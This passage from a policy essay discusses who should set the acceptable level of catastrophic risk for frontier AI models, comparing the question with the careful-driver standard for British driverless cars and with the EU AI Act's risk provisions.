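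Parliament's baseline, the careful driver, is also a fairly good guide to what people accept. It excludes drunk and reckless drivers, whom the public may merely tolerate, and that would be a poor reason to allow equally dangerous cars. The baseline could still change. Automatic braking may make human drivers safer, and if driverless cars take over most journeys, regulators may have too few human drivers left for a comparison. They could then keep the last reliable human crash rate as a fixed baseline.

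Frontier AI has no such baseline for its worst dangers. For example, there is no publicly accepted record of licensed human advisers against which to judge the risk that a model will help terrorists make a pathogen.

### Who should set the level

The case for letting developers set the acceptable level of risk is that they know their models best and can revise their criteria in weeks, while a legislature may need years. A fixed legal number could also be badly wrong because risk estimates for frontier AI are so poor. But developers profit from a lenient level, bear little of the harm, and compete with one another. Suppose one signatory to the Code accepts up to 0.10 points of added risk a year and another accepts up to 0.30. Only the second can make the guarded release, which adds 0.20 points and brings in $8bn. The first has to sell to vetted customers, which brings in $3bn, so it earns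 $5bn less for being more careful, even though both companies might comply with the Code.

A regulator could remove this disadvantage by setting one level for everyone. It could also leave the judgment to companies but give them more guidance, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* recommended while the EU was still negotiating the law. The article argued that the Commission's original approach, which required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, was unworkable. It supported amendments to include reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations in the judgment, with guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. The final Article 9 refers to "relevant" residual risks instead of "any", but doesn't expressly require the judgment to be reasonable.

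Regulators have weaknesses of their own. They depend on developers for much of their information, and the companies they oversee may win them over. They may also be too strict, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice a useful product they blocked.

The best argument for letting a legislature or a citizens' assembly decide how much risk is acceptable is that the question is partly moral. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe takes expertise, but experts have no special authority to decide how much of that chance other people should bear. Most respondents in Schuett and colleagues' survey would have preferred a mixed panel to companies acting alone. One difficulty is that few people have any feel for a probability such as one in two thousand, so their answers may depend on the wording of the question.

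Another difficulty is that no national body represents everyone at risk. The EU has about 450 million people, less than 6% of the world's eight billion. If it counted only harm to its own residents, and the harm were spread evenly across the world's population, it would value a $1,000bn worldwide catastrophe at about $56bn. The risk limit it set could then be far too lenient for everyone else.

These bodies can share the work, as they do for British driverless cars. Parliament set the standard, a careful and competent driver, and the transport secretary must turn it into principles after consulting interested groups. Manufacturers then supply evidence about their vehicles, and officials decide whether that evidence is good enough. An AI law could similarly have legislators describe the tolerable level of risk, regulators translate it into tiers and tests, and developers prove that their models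 pass. The EU's Code already requires tiers, a safety margin and a written justification, so the main change would be that someone other than the developer decides which tier is unacceptable.
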